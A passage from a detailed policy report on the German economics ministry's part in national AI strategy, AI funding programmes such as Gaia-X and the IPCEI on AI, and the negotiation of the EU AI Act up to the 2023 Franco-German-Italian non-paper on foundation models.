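# Germany's Federal Economics Ministry in AI strategy and the EU AI Act

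## What the ministry does on AI and who shares the work

Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs is responsible for industry, energy, trade and competition. Since 2018 it has also been one of the main bodies making German policy on artificial intelligence. It co-wrote the national AI strategy, pays companies to develop and adopt AI, and shared the job of negotiating for Germany on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. The ministry has always shared responsibility for AI policy, and in May 2025 a good part of its role moved to a new digital ministry.

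The ministry has changed its name twice since 2021, so it appears under three abbreviations. Until December 2021 it was the BMWi, led by Peter Altmaier, a Christian Democrat and close ally of Angela Merkel. Robert Habeck of the Greens then added climate protection to its title and ran it as the BMWK until May 2025. Since then it has been the BMWE, the ministry for economic affairs and energy, led by Katherina Reiche, a Christian Democrat who previously worked in the energy industry.

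### Who holds the pen

Germany's chancellor sets the general direction of policy, but the constitution lets each minister run a department independently, and ministers guard that freedom closely. Drafting bills is largely up to the ministries, according to the Sustainable Governance Indicators project. The Chancellery has around 620 staff and follows the ministries' work through units that mirror them.

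It matters a great deal which ministry has the lead (*Federführung*, roughly "holding the pen") on a German AI measure. One or more ministries draft and steer the measure. They must consult the other ministries whose field it touches, and those ministries can block agreement. Two texts govern this process, according to Netzwerk EBD (2025), the network of the European Movement in Germany. An organisational decree defines each ministry's responsibilities and approval rights, and the ministries' joint rules of procedure fix who has to be involved (the finance ministry on financial issues, for example). When two ministries share the lead and their ministers belong to different parties, neither can act without the other, which is a large part of why the last coalition quarrelled over the AI Act.

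The ministry also has influence through Germany's EU policy, which it coordinates with the Foreign Office. A German-language chart by Netzwerk EBD (2025) shows that it issues Germany's instructions for one of the two formations of Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels that settles the Council's position before ministers vote. The chart dates from September 2025, so the ministry kept this role after that May's reorganisation. This is a coordinating role, and the ministry leading on a file still works out Germany's position.

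### The 2018 strategy

Ministries shared responsibility for the AI strategy from the start. The cabinet adopted key points on 18 July 2018. The government then held a nationwide online consultation and expert forums, and found the comments "broadly in line" with its goals. The ministries for research, economics and labour wrote the full text together, and the cabinet adopted it on 15 November.

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) covers only what it calls "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems, and not machines with the general abilities of a human. Its promises follow the interests of the three ministries that wrote it fairly closely. The research ministry was responsible for at least 100 new professorships and a network of at least twelve research centres. The planned AI observatory and the safeguards for works councils, the elected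 bodies that represent employees inside German firms, reflect the labour ministry's concerns.

The economics ministry was responsible for getting AI into companies. Its advice centres for the *Mittelstand*, Germany's small and medium-sized firms, were to send "AI trainers" to at least 1,000 companies a year. The budget of EXIST, its programme for university start-ups, was to double in 2019. There were also plans for venture capital, company test beds and a cloud platform where firms could share and analyse data. The ministry soon pursued the platform idea as Gaia-X.

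The government had meant to revise the strategy in early 2020 but did so only in December, after the start of the pandemic and seven more expert forums on subjects from health care to Industrie 4.0 (the German label for networked factories). The revised strategy (Bundesregierung, 2020) gave more room to climate protection, pandemic control and European cooperation. It also cited a study, published by the economics ministry that year, in which only about six percent of the surveyed companies used AI. The figure was awkward for the ministry in particular, because spreading AI among firms was its part of the plan. The government responded by expanding the same kind of support.

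### The money, and the missing split

The 2019 federal budget set aside €500 million for the strategy for 2019 and the following years, as a first step towards about €3 billion by 2025. In June 2020 the governing parties added €2 billion in their pandemic recovery package, which brought the promised total to €5 billion.

Less than that reached the ministries. The OECD, in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, put the amount distributed among them at €3.5 billion, of which €3.38 billion had gone to specific projects by June 2024. So the ministries had committed nearly everything they had received, while €1.5 billion of the promise had not arrived. In its *Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany* of 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, doubted whether the government would ever release the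 full sum. The review puts German public spending on AI at €6 per person a year, against €6.6 in France, €6.5 in Britain and €7.5 in the United States. The German figure matches €3.5 billion spread over seven years and some 83 million people. On the same arithmetic the full €5 billion would have come to about €8.60, more than any of the other three, so Germany's low ranking depends on the part of the promise that stayed on paper. (The comparison is rough in any case, because the American number covers only research and development.)

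It is unclear how much of the €3.5 billion went to the economics ministry. Even after surveying and interviewing governments for its 2024 stocktaking, the OECD noted that details of the allocation "across areas or ministries are not explicitly provided". Adding up individual programmes, such as the €280 million for the ministry's AI innovation competition, gives a minimum at best, because programmes run over different periods, some draw on EU money, and nobody outside government can tell which count towards the €3.5 billion. Without knowing the ministry's share, one cannot say whether it achieved more per euro than the research ministry, or whether its weight in the strategy grew or shrank when Habeck took over from Altmaier.

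Other ways of checking are weak too. The OECD found few targets and no roadmap with concrete steps and dates, and each ministry monitors its own measures. The three lead ministries had invited the OECD to help with their evaluation, which if anything makes these criticisms more believable. The OECD proposed putting oversight of the strategy in the Chancellery, above the ministries that compete for the work.

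### A crowded field under Habeck

Germany's ministries competed most over AI work between 2021 and 2025. Five had a claim to it: the economics ministry, held by the Greens; the labour ministry, held by the Social Democrats; and the ministries for research, justice, and digital affairs and transport, which the liberal FDP held for most of the period.

The research ministry published its own AI action plan, BMBF (2023), alongside the strategy it shared with the economics and labour ministries. The digital and transport ministry ran MISSION KI, an initiative that developed a voluntary quality standard for AI systems, while the economics and justice ministries jointly led on the EU AI Act, which would set compulsory standards. The labour ministry co-led the strategy and funded places where small firms could try out AI at work, similar to the economics ministry's advice centres. Habeck also had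 a commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, Anna Christmann, a Green member of the Bundestag who also coordinated the government's aerospace policy. She gave AI companies a contact in the ministry, but a commissioner has no authority over policy that other ministries lead.

*Für ein echtes Digitalministerium* (2024), by the digital industry's trade association Bitkom, is the sharpest criticism of this arrangement. It describes a "diffusion of responsibility", counts only 28 percent of the projects in the government's digital strategy as complete at the end of 2024, and calls for shared leads to become an absolute exception. Bitkom was lobbying for a digital ministry, so it had an interest in portraying the existing set-up as a failure, and projects can be slow for reasons other than divided responsibility. But the paper's own overview of ministry responsibilities unintentionally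 supports the criticism, because it places the AI strategy with the research ministry and does not mention AI under the economics ministry. Other outsiders probably found the joint lead even harder to follow than the industry's own lobby did.

### The decree of 6 May 2025

Friedrich Merz redrew the map on 6 May 2025 with an organisational decree that took effect at once. It created the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, or BMDS, which Karsten Wildberger has headed since. The text in the federal law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), moves these powers that bear on AI or on the economics ministry:

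| Power | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Digital policy (except post), digital economy, digital sovereignty, availability of data, law on the use of data | Economics | BMDS |
| "Investment reviews" and the Digital-Gipfel | Economics | BMDS |
| Better regulation and cutting bureaucracy | Economics | BMDS |
| Lead on implementing the AI Act in Germany | Justice | BMDS |
| Digital and data policy, digital infrastructure | Transport | BMDS |
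| General innovation and technology policy, development of digital technologies, the Hightech-Agenda, gigafactories, the innovation agency SPRIND, games, space | Economics | Research |
| Climate protection | Economics | Environment |

The words "artificial intelligence" do not occur in the decree, which refers to AI only in the name of the AI Act and perhaps in "gigafactories", the EU's word for very large AI computing centres. Bitkom (2025) nevertheless counted AI among the new ministry's subjects a day later, and that reading proved correct. The economics ministry's half of the work on the AI Act must have been transferred under the broad heading of digital policy, because the decree names only the justice ministry as the previous lead on the Act. Under a general clause, every transfer includes the related European and international work, so the work in Brussels moved too, along with the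 posts and money for the transferred tasks.

The research ministry took over general questions of technology policy and the development of digital technologies from the economics ministry. Both responsibilities had supported the economics ministry's claim to fund AI research as well as AI in firms.

Public information about the AI unit's head confirms the move. Evelyn Graß joined the economics ministry in 2016 and took over its AI unit, VIA2, in early 2023, according to a conference biography, AIDAQ's *Evelyn Grass*. Both that page and the slides of her talk, *Status Update*, place her in the economics ministry under its current English name, so the unit probably stayed there for a while after the decree. The organisation chart of BMDS (2026), dated 1 May, gives only the surname Graß for the head of its unit "Künstliche Intelligenz", but in an interview, Apolitical's *Building AI governance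 that keeps pace with technology*, she confirms that she now heads the AI unit in the new ministry. She also says that her team needs "a strong economic perspective" and has to understand what matters to businesses, which suggests that BMDS has taken over the economics ministry's outlook on AI regulation.

The economics ministry used to run the Digital-Gipfel, the government's summit with the digital industry, and the 2018 summit in Nuremberg dealt only with AI. By November 2026, BMDS was in charge of the summit. Reiche spoke there that month about "physical AI", meaning AI in machines, robots and production, as Euronews' *Wirtschaftsministerin* (2026) reported.

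### What stayed

The decree lists only the responsibilities that were transferred, so the ones the ministry kept have to be inferred from what it omits. Industrial policy, energy, competition law and support for small firms are not among the transfers. BMWE's *Bilanz nach 12 Monaten* of May 2026, which reviews the ministry's first twelve months under Reiche, is consistent with this. It covers electricity prices, power stations, EXIST, microelectronics and a law on regulatory test beds.

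The nine-page record mentions AI twice. It lists AI with biotech and defence as a field that the Deutschlandfonds, a fund with about €30 billion in public money and guarantees, can help finance, and it describes AI as a tool for speeding up permits for hydrogen pipelines. It does not mention the AI Act, but it is a publicity document, so the omission should not be read as a lack of interest. The record also gives cutting bureaucracy a prominent place, although the decree had handed that subject to BMDS a year earlier, so the ministry evidently still works on subjects it no longer leads.

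In December 2026 the ministry held an AI conference in Berlin, where Reiche set the goal of making Germany a leading international location for industrial AI by 2030. She conceded that the United States and China lead in language models but said the race in industrial AI was still open. Knauth (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, gives the ministry's definition of industrial AI as marketable uses of AI in industry that learn from the data of machines, plants and products and from the experience of the people who work with them. An example is software that detects wear in sensor data before a machine fails. The definition fits the division of powers because it ties AI to factories, which are still the ministry's responsibility.

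Several of the ministry's other powers also affect AI. It has long screened foreign takeovers of sensitive technology firms, but it is unclear how much of that task has passed to BMDS because the decree mentions it only with the single word "Investitionsprüfungen" (investment screenings). The ministry writes German competition law, under which the Federal Cartel Office can ban certain conduct by dominant digital groups such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It subsidises chip factories and lists the government's microelectronics strategy among its achievements. As the energy ministry, it drafted the Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, which set rules on power use and waste heat for large data centres.

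## Funding AI: competitions, Gaia-X and industrial projects

The ministry awards most of its AI money as grants. Peter Altmaier explained the reasoning behind this spending in his National Industrial Strategy 2030, a draft he presented in February 2019. He argued that size decides which companies survive in some markets, and that American and Chinese internet companies had grown too large for a mid-sized European rival to catch up unaided. He expected whoever controlled AI and its data to eventually take a share of the profits on cars and machines as well. He therefore wanted governments to help create large European providers, as France and Germany had done with the aircraft maker Airbus. Altmaier listed companies whose success he considered a national interest, among them Siemens and Deutsche Bank. He also wanted looser European merger rules and a way for the state to buy temporary stakes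 in firms to prevent foreign takeovers.

Many German economists disliked nearly all of the draft. The German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government independently, doubted that officials can know in advance which firms or technologies will succeed. Without that knowledge, subsidies tend to go to firms that are already large and well connected, which keeps out newcomers that might have done better. Associations of family-owned firms were angry because they found little in the draft for themselves. Altmaier's final version of November 2019 dropped the list of companies and gave the Mittelstand more attention.

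The economists' case is strongest for an ailing bank and weaker for cloud computing, where each new customer helps the leader become cheaper and better. A government that stays neutral in such a market in practice leaves the leader in place. This is a real market problem, but a ministry may be unable to solve it. In its AI programmes the ministry settled for a middle course, paying groups of companies and research institutes to build shared systems in the hope that European alternatives would grow out of them.

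### The AI innovation competition

In 2019 the ministry opened the federal AI innovation competition to fund platforms that could bring AI to a whole branch of the economy. More than 130 consortia applied, 35 were invited to turn their idea into a detailed plan, and 16 won three years of funding. The ministry's brochure *Entwicklung digitaler Technologien* (BMWi, 2020) puts the first call at about €160 million for some 250 partners, an average of about €10 million per project but only €640,000 per partner. The winning projects covered fields including construction, farming, health care and quantum computing. Two more calls followed in 2020, one of them on using AI against pandemics and other crises, and a later round dealt with generative AI for small firms.

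Baden-Württemberg runs a far smaller competition with the same name as the federal one. Its second round paid about €11.4 million to 44 projects, according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW, or an average of roughly €260,000 each.

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) belonged to at least six of the 16 winning federal consortia. Siemens, SAP and Bosch were each in two of those six. Awarding the money to consortia did not keep it from the incumbents the economists had worried about, although many small firms also took part.

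DFKI led SPAICER, one of the winning projects, which received more than €10 million over three years, according to DFKI's *SPAICER project wins the AI innovation competition*. The project's partners wanted software that uses data to predict disruptions, such as a broken tool, a late delivery or half a shift falling ill, and then adjusts the production plan. They planned it as a set of separate services that a factory could combine, with common standards for exchanging data and models. Partners included the car-parts maker Schaeffler, the glass maker Schott and Feintool, which stamps precision metal parts.

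The funding ran until the end of 2022. Research partners published methods and built demonstrators, for instance for detecting wear in stamping tools. The project aimed to reduce the hours that the factories involved lost to breakdowns, but evidence of whether it did so is much harder to find.

The ministry hires researchers to support its programmes. For the generative-AI round, the tender notice *Wissenschaftliche Begleitung, Vernetzung, Ergebnistransfer und Programmkoordinierung*, listed on Stotles, gives their tasks as scientific support, networking, transfer of results and coordination. A team hired to help the projects is badly placed to judge whether they were worth the money.

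### Gaia-X

Gaia-X addressed the larger problem of pooling company data. German companies wanted to do this for AI and other purposes, but most European firms rent their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data from American providers even when the data is stored in Europe. Switching providers is expensive. A car maker is also reluctant to put production data into a system that its suppliers and rivals use unless it can control who sees which data.

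Altmaier presented Gaia-X at the Digital-Gipfel in Dortmund in October 2019, and many people took it for a planned European cloud. In June 2020 he relaunched it with his French colleague Bruno Le Maire and 22 founding companies and institutes, eleven from each country. The founders set up a non-profit association in Brussels.

The association writes rules for services and commissions software that checks whether they comply, but it does not run a cloud itself. A provider first describes its service in a machine-readable, digitally signed file, including where the servers are and which country's law applies. A clearing house, usually operated by an IT company, checks the file against the rules and issues a certificate. Providers can also apply for a label, whose highest level requires protection from access under non-European law. To share data, each firm installs a connector, a program that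 releases a data set to a named partner under stated conditions, such as use for one purpose for three months. The data stays with its owner until both sides agree, but once a partner has a copy, the owner relies mostly on the contract to enforce those conditions.

The ministry paid for part of the software and held another competition to encourage its use. In 2021 it picked 16 winners from 131 bids, including projects on health and marine data, and planned to spend nearly €190 million. After the change of government, only eleven of the 16 went ahead, sharing well over €100 million. By July 2024 the ministry had awarded no new grants that year from its budget line for "sovereign data infrastructure and artificial intelligence", according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question (Deutscher Bundestag's *Zuwendungen und Ausgaben des Bundes aus dem Einzelplan 0901 im Jahr 2024*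 (2024)).

By then Gaia-X had a bad reputation. The association had admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members, along with the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba. Only firms headquartered in Europe could sit on the board, but the others could join the working groups that draft the rules. In November 2021 the French cloud provider Scaleway, one of the founders, announced it was leaving. Its chief executive, Yann Lechelle, complained that the project had got bogged down and was helping to preserve the market as it was. In Germany Frank Karlitschek, the head of the software company Nextcloud, blamed the American members for slowing and diluting the work. Others pointed out that years of meetings had produced many documents but hardly any products that customers could buy.

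Gaia-X was never supposed to be a cloud, as its defenders point out. They argue that a common rulebook is useful only if the providers that most firms already use adopt it, and that the labels help customers who want a purely European service find one. But Altmaier had promoted the project as a way for Europe to regain its digital sovereignty, and it has achieved little toward that goal. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022. Most of that fall came before Gaia-X had anything to offer, so the project cannot be blamed for it, but the share has hardly moved since 2022.

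The Gaia-X association still exists in 2026 and still has supporters. In April, a working group led partly by the Fraunhofer institutes, Germany's network for applied research, gave the French and German governments a report on industrial AI (Fraunhofer's *Franco-German AI Executives' Dialogue*, 2026). According to MyBusinessFuture's *AI Report* (2026), the report recommends Gaia-X nodes for keeping control of data. The ministry appears to have moved on, as its June 2026 rules for the next large AI programme do not mention Gaia-X.

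### Data networks for cars and factories

The idea has done better where an industry had a concrete reason to share data. Catena-X, founded in 2021 by car makers, suppliers and software companies with more than €100 million from the ministry, links firms along the car supply chain. A manufacturer can use it to trace a faulty part back through several suppliers, or to add up a component's carbon emissions without learning all the details of how the supplier makes it. New EU reporting duties on batteries also encourage firms to join, and car makers can put more pressure on their suppliers to do so than customers in most other industries can.

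Manufacturing-X extends the model to other industries. Its best-known project, Factory-X, connects the companies that equip factories. According to the Bundestag answer, Siemens receives €12.8 million between early 2024 and mid-2026, SAP €12.6 million, the Catena-X association €3.8 million, and Instawerk, a firm that arranges made-to-order parts, €171,000. The larger grants are reasonable because large partners do more of the work and pay more of their own money. Still, the money for building common software mostly goes to big companies, while small ones are supposed to benefit later by using it.

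### The language models

The ministry also made modest efforts to get a German language model. SPEAKER, one of the winners of the 2019 competition, aimed to build a voice assistant "Made in Germany" for companies. After OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how much a single very large model could do, the German AI association, KI Bundesverband, started a campaign called LEAM (Large European AI Models). The ministry paid for a feasibility study, which appeared in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT had become famous. The study proposed a dedicated data centre with about 4,500 specialised AI chips, at an estimated cost of €350–400 million, but the government did not build it.

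OpenGPT-X, a winner of the Gaia-X competition, received about €14 million, around four percent of that sum. Two Fraunhofer institutes led it, and the partners included the Jülich research centre and Aleph Alpha, then Germany's best-known language-model company. In November 2024 they released Teuken-7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that anyone can download. The team trained it from scratch in all 24 official EU languages, and about half of the text was in languages other than English.

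They also built their own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before the model reads it. Tokenizers made mainly for English cut Finnish or German words into many pieces, which makes answers in those languages slower and more expensive, while Teuken's tokenizer produces fewer. The model's test results were respectable for its size. Averaged over 21 European languages, it came close to Meta's Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters and did well at completing descriptions of everyday situations, but it fell clearly behind on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge. Meta had trained Llama on several times as much text.

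Deutsche Telekom added Teuken to the models it offers business customers. The project also trained people, some of whom moved on to SOOFI, a larger open model that the ministry began funding in late 2025 with about €20 million. OpenGPT-X delivered what it had promised as a research project, but its budget was too small to produce a rival to the leading commercial models, as the cost estimate in the LEAM study had already implied.

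### The turn to industrial AI

"We probably won't win the race when it comes to large language models," Katherina Reiche said in August 2026, according to the dpa report *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026). She added that Germany was very well placed in industrial AI because few places have as much data from complicated production processes. In December she called AI in industry a "Jahrhundertchance", the chance of a century (dpa-AFX's *Reiche* (2026)).

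Her argument makes sense up to a point. Data from a steel mill or a packaging line is not on the internet, so a Californian company cannot simply collect it. But the data is scattered across thousands of firms that are reluctant to share it, the same problem Gaia-X ran into. Industrial AI also increasingly uses general models as a component, for example to let workers instruct robots in ordinary language. Giving up the race for language models therefore does not end the dependence on foreign companies for language models, computing and data platforms that Fraunhofer warns of, even though it too sees Germany's chance in industrial AI.

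Computing power is a weak spot, as Euronews noted when Reiche spoke at the Digital-Gipfel. Deutsche Telekom opened an "Industrial AI Cloud" in Munich in February 2026 to make German firms less reliant on American providers (DW, *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China*, 2026), though it runs on chips from the American company Nvidia.

The rest of the government is still pursuing language models. The federal AI roadmap of May 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, plans access to a powerful base model in Germany by 2027 and a frontier model, one of the world's best, by 2030. The economics ministry shares responsibility for the base model, while the research ministry, SPRIND and the federal states are responsible for the frontier model.

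In July 2026 Reiche relaunched Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of companies, associations and researchers that has worked on connected factories since 2013. Her goal is to have AI throughout German industry by 2030. The platform's new steering group includes 17 industrial companies, among them Siemens, SAP, Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, and had until September to produce a work plan, according to the news report *Reiche* (2026). Altmaier's 2019 draft also named some of these companies. Smaller firms can join the platform.

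### The IPCEI on AI

The largest new sum is for the Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) on artificial intelligence. EU law normally restricts subsidies to companies because they distort competition, but an IPCEI lets several states subsidise a joint technology project, provided that the benefits reach beyond the subsidised firms. Nineteen member states are preparing this one. When the ministry asked for project ideas in December 2025, Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry* (2025) reported a planned volume of more than €1 billion. Companies applying alone needed a project worth over €50 million, and joint projects generally had to exceed €20 million.

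The funding rules of June 2026 are mainly for "associated partners", who join the European project without being among its core companies. BMWE's *Bekanntmachung der Richtlinie zur Förderung von innovativen Vorhaben* (2026) sets these terms:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may apply | Companies with a site in Germany, universities and research bodies, normally as a consortium led by a company |
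| What for | Data tools, open base models, models for particular industries, AI services, cloud and edge software |
| Basic grant | 25% of eligible costs |
| Additions | 10 points for medium-sized firms, 20 for small ones, 15 for qualifying cooperation or widely shared results |
| Limits | 60% of costs and €25 million per company and project, usually for at most 36 months |

A small firm in a suitable consortium can thus get the full 60 percent, which would be €3 million towards costs of €5 million. A large company in the same consortium gets 40 percent. Recipients do not have to repay the grants. Research bodies can receive up to 100 percent for their non-commercial work.

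The programme builds on an earlier IPCEI for cloud computing, which the European Commission approved in December 2023 with up to €1.2 billion from seven states. Its companies, working under the name 8ra, develop software that lets a customer spread work across data centres of different providers and across "edge" computers, small machines that process data on the factory floor. Under the call in the federal gazette, Bundesanzeiger (2025), 8ra is to carry on the results of the AI project after the funding ends. This is a sensible response to an old weakness of the ministry's programmes, whose platforms tended to lose their staff once the grant ran out, but it assumes that 8ra itself will find paying customers.

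Start-ups have separate routes to public money. Ten university-based centres won the ministry's Startup Factories contest in 2025, including Southwest X, in which DFKI is a partner. In its twelve-month review, the ministry credits its WIN initiative with mobilising about €2.6 billion for young companies, but that figure covers start-ups of all kinds, not just AI companies. The federal roadmap sets a target of 4,000 German AI start-ups by 2030, four times the number in 2025.

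### Did the money work?

The obvious test of this funding is AI adoption, which has risen. The ministry's 2020 study found that about six percent of firms used AI. Germany's statistical office counted 12 percent of companies with at least ten employees in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025. Industry surveys give higher numbers. AIDAQ's *Industrial AI* (2025) reports that 42 percent of industrial firms used AI in production in early 2025, and almost half of the electrical and digital companies surveyed by ZVEI, their trade association, use industrial AI. These sources are not directly comparable because they cover different firms, and a company whose marketing department uses a chatbot may count the same as one that runs a production line with AI. The roadmap sets a more demanding target, which is for over half of small and medium-sized manufacturers to use AI in their core processes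 by 2029.

None of this shows that the grants caused the increase. The steepest rise came after the release of ChatGPT, which firms could try without a subsidy, and AI use rose across the EU in the same years. Denmark, at 42 percent, was well ahead of Germany in 2025. Firms that win grants are also keener and better run, so they would probably have adopted AI sooner anyway. A fairer test, which would also be cheap, would compare the 16 winners of the 2019 competition with the 19 finalists that wrote equally detailed plans but got no money to carry them out. IPCEI recipients must supply data for up to two years after their project, but under the rules the ministry "can" commission an evaluation and is not required to.

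Support for small firms is cheap by comparison, and its effects are even harder to measure. According to the Bundestag answer, the Hannover centre of Mittelstand-Digital, the ministry's advice network, received about €2.3 million for two years, less than a fifth of what Siemens received for its part in Factory-X. Free advice might save a joinery from buying the wrong software, but that benefit would not show up in an adoption survey. Digital Jetzt, the ministry's grant programme for small firms' own digital investments, expired at the end of 2023.

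The main bottleneck for industrial AI may come after the pilot project. Bitkom's *Industrielle KI am Standort Deutschland skalieren* (2026) describes the spread of industrial AI as a problem of implementation rather than knowledge, and the author Thomas Ramge told DW that German pilots fail to grow into firms' core operations because many companies lack a clear strategy. The ministry nevertheless forecasts that AI will add at least one percentage point to annual growth from 2026 onward, a large gain for an economy that shrank in 2023 and 2024.

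The digital ministry (BMDS) surveyed stakeholders in March 2026 and received 1,170 usable responses. Its *Auswertung der Stakeholder-Umfrage zur Förderung digitaler Schlüsseltechnologien* (2026) concludes that respondents want help getting products to market more than a further expansion of research funding. Even so, 74 percent named lack of finance as an obstacle and 61 percent named bureaucracy, while only 11 percent blamed weak demand. Sixty percent took part because they or their organisation might apply for the funding, so their enthusiasm for a new programme proves little. Their complaint about the gap between prototype and product is more credible because it matches what happened to Gaia-X and several of the competition's platforms. The IPCEI rules address roughly that gap by offering grants for technology between a tested component and a complete system. Applicants first submit a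 project outline of up to 20 pages, followed by the formal application, although 82 percent of respondents had wanted less paperwork and faster decisions for small firms.

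## Negotiating the EU AI Act, 2020 to 2024

The ministry was paying companies to build AI while it negotiated, jointly with the justice ministry, the law that would regulate them. BMWi's *EU-Handbuch* (2020), its manual for officials, describes the negotiating procedure. The unit that leads on a subject at home also leads on it in Brussels. It has to get the other ministries to agree on a single position, because German officials must present the same one in every Council meeting. If the ministries' units disagree, the dispute goes first to their heads of department, then to a monthly meeting of the ministries' Europe directors, then to a committee of state secretaries (the most senior officials below the ministers), and finally to the cabinet. The lead ministry then drafts the voting instruction for Germany's ambassador in Coreper.

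If the ministries still disagree on the day of the vote, Germany abstains. In Brussels this is called the "German vote", and Netzwerk EBD warns that it can seriously weaken Germany's negotiating position. Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. But Germany, with almost a fifth of the population, cannot block a law alone. Blocking one takes at least four states with more than 35 percent of the population, and the other states can often build a majority without Germany and without offering it anything. Olaf Scholz's coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and FDP abstained on EU laws on supply chains, platform work and forced labour, according to Table.Media's *German Vote* (2024). It also came close to abstaining on the AI Act.

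### From the White Paper to the Council's position

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper that proposed binding rules only for "high-risk" AI. A system would generally count as high-risk if both its sector and its intended use were dangerous. The German federal government, then under Merkel, wanted to go further. It pointed out that this two-part test would miss a dangerous use in an unlisted sector, and that the Commission already needed exceptions for hiring software and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). It asked for more than two risk classes, a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents. It also supported compulsory checks before such systems go on sale and binding requirements for training data.

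The reply also reflected the economics ministry's usual concerns. Harmless applications were to face no special checks, research might get exemptions, and manufacturers were to keep using the testing procedures they already knew from product law. Still, Berlin wanted more regulation in 2020 than its 2023 position would suggest, including rules on how developers build their systems.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained several of these ideas, including graded risk classes, a register and incident reports. Germany elected a new parliament that September, and the new coalition's agreement of December 2021 became the starting point for Germany's position. The three parties backed the AI Act and a risk-based approach with several levels. They also promised to avoid advance regulation that would hold back innovation, although the Act mostly concerns checks on systems before they reach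 the market. Under the agreement, each party could interpret the Act in its own way, and they postponed settling their differences.

The parties had been clearer on biometric surveillance, promising that EU law would rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. Twenty-four civil society organisations reminded the government of that promise in a November 2022 open letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2022). Germany took a narrower position in the Council. A justice ministry official later told the Bundestag's digital committee that Germany wanted to ban real-time identification but allow identification afterwards from recorded footage. Even this narrower ban won no majority among the member states.

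On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted its negotiating position, which allowed the police to identify people in real time in certain cases. Germany supported the text and attached a statement for the minutes, *Erklärung Deutschlands* (Council of the EU, 2022). Divided governments commonly vote yes and record their objections, which avoids an abstention but does not change the text.

Six days later the digital ministers of Germany's 16 federal states complained about the federal government's performance. In *Positionierung der Länder gegenüber der geplanten KI-Verordnung der Europäischen Union* (2022), they urged it to negotiate with more commitment and a clear focus on innovation. They wanted a narrower definition of AI, whereas the federal government in 2020 had wanted one that covered as many applications as possible. They also opposed any further spread of compulsory testing by outside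 bodies. The Council had already settled its position, so the appeal would have been more useful earlier. The states did anticipate the problem of general-purpose models. Less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they wrote that such models could transform the market, that companies from outside Europe dominated it, and that the law should both strengthen European open models and contain safeguards for risky uses.

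### The non-paper of November 2023

The Council had left most of the rules for foundation models to a later decision by the Commission. The European Parliament wanted them in the law itself, and in June 2023 it voted for duties on all foundation model developers. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of the year, sought a two-tier compromise, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most powerful. On 17 November the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. A day later Germany, France and Italy circulated a two-page non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*.

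The three governments started from the principle that the Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology. Volker Wissing, the FDP's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to do this if it wanted to play in the top league, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. On this view, the high-risk rules already apply once somebody puts a model into hiring software or a medical device, so rules for the model itself are unnecessary. But the company making the hiring software cannot see how the model was trained and can do little about its faults. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2023), an ally of the three governments, conceded this. It warned that without proper documentation, the firms using the models, many of them small, would face high costs and a liability risk they could not manage. The governments answered that developers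 would have to supply the necessary information, but not under detailed statutory rules.

The governments also claimed that the risks of AI come from how people use it, not from the underlying technology. This claim is weaker than the legal principle. A chatbot that helps a criminal write malicious software is dangerous even if nobody builds it into a high-risk product, and its developer is best placed to prevent that. The governments partly conceded this in the non-paper, which called for codes of conduct to protect models against abuse and mentioned red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Testing a model this way would make little sense if all the risk came from its later use. A better defence of the governments' position is that nobody in 2023 knew which tests worked well enough to write into law.

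Their third argument was against "un-tested norms". Wissing told the Bundestag committee that AI was changing so fast that a law might soon fit it badly and drive developers abroad. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had joined the AI company Mistral, warned that the Act could kill the company. Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI* reported that Habeck said at the Digital-Gipfel in Jena that Europe should not regulate to the point where "only Elon Musk remains". At the same summit, Carla Hustedt of the Mercator Foundation replied that fear of falling behind was no reason to copy the American or Chinese approach. The non-paper does not estimate what the rules would cost a European developer. A code of conduct for foundation models was also untested, but it would have been easier to correct than a regulation that took three years to negotiate.

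Instead of facing statutory duties, each developer would publish a model card, which might give the number of parameters, the intended use, known limits and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. Harry Borovick, a lawyer at the AI company Luminance, told ITPro that the plan had "little teeth". Parliament's co-negotiator Brando Benifei had already said that taking the rules out of the law might break the deadlock but was not what he wanted, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Eulerpool's *Critical two weeks directional switches for Germany* reported that AlgorithmWatch and the University of Amsterdam wanted data access for researchers and compulsory assessments of a model's effects on human rights. A card can include results only from tests that the developer chose to run. The governments replied that the cards would be compulsory and that a new AI body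 could write guidelines and check the cards.

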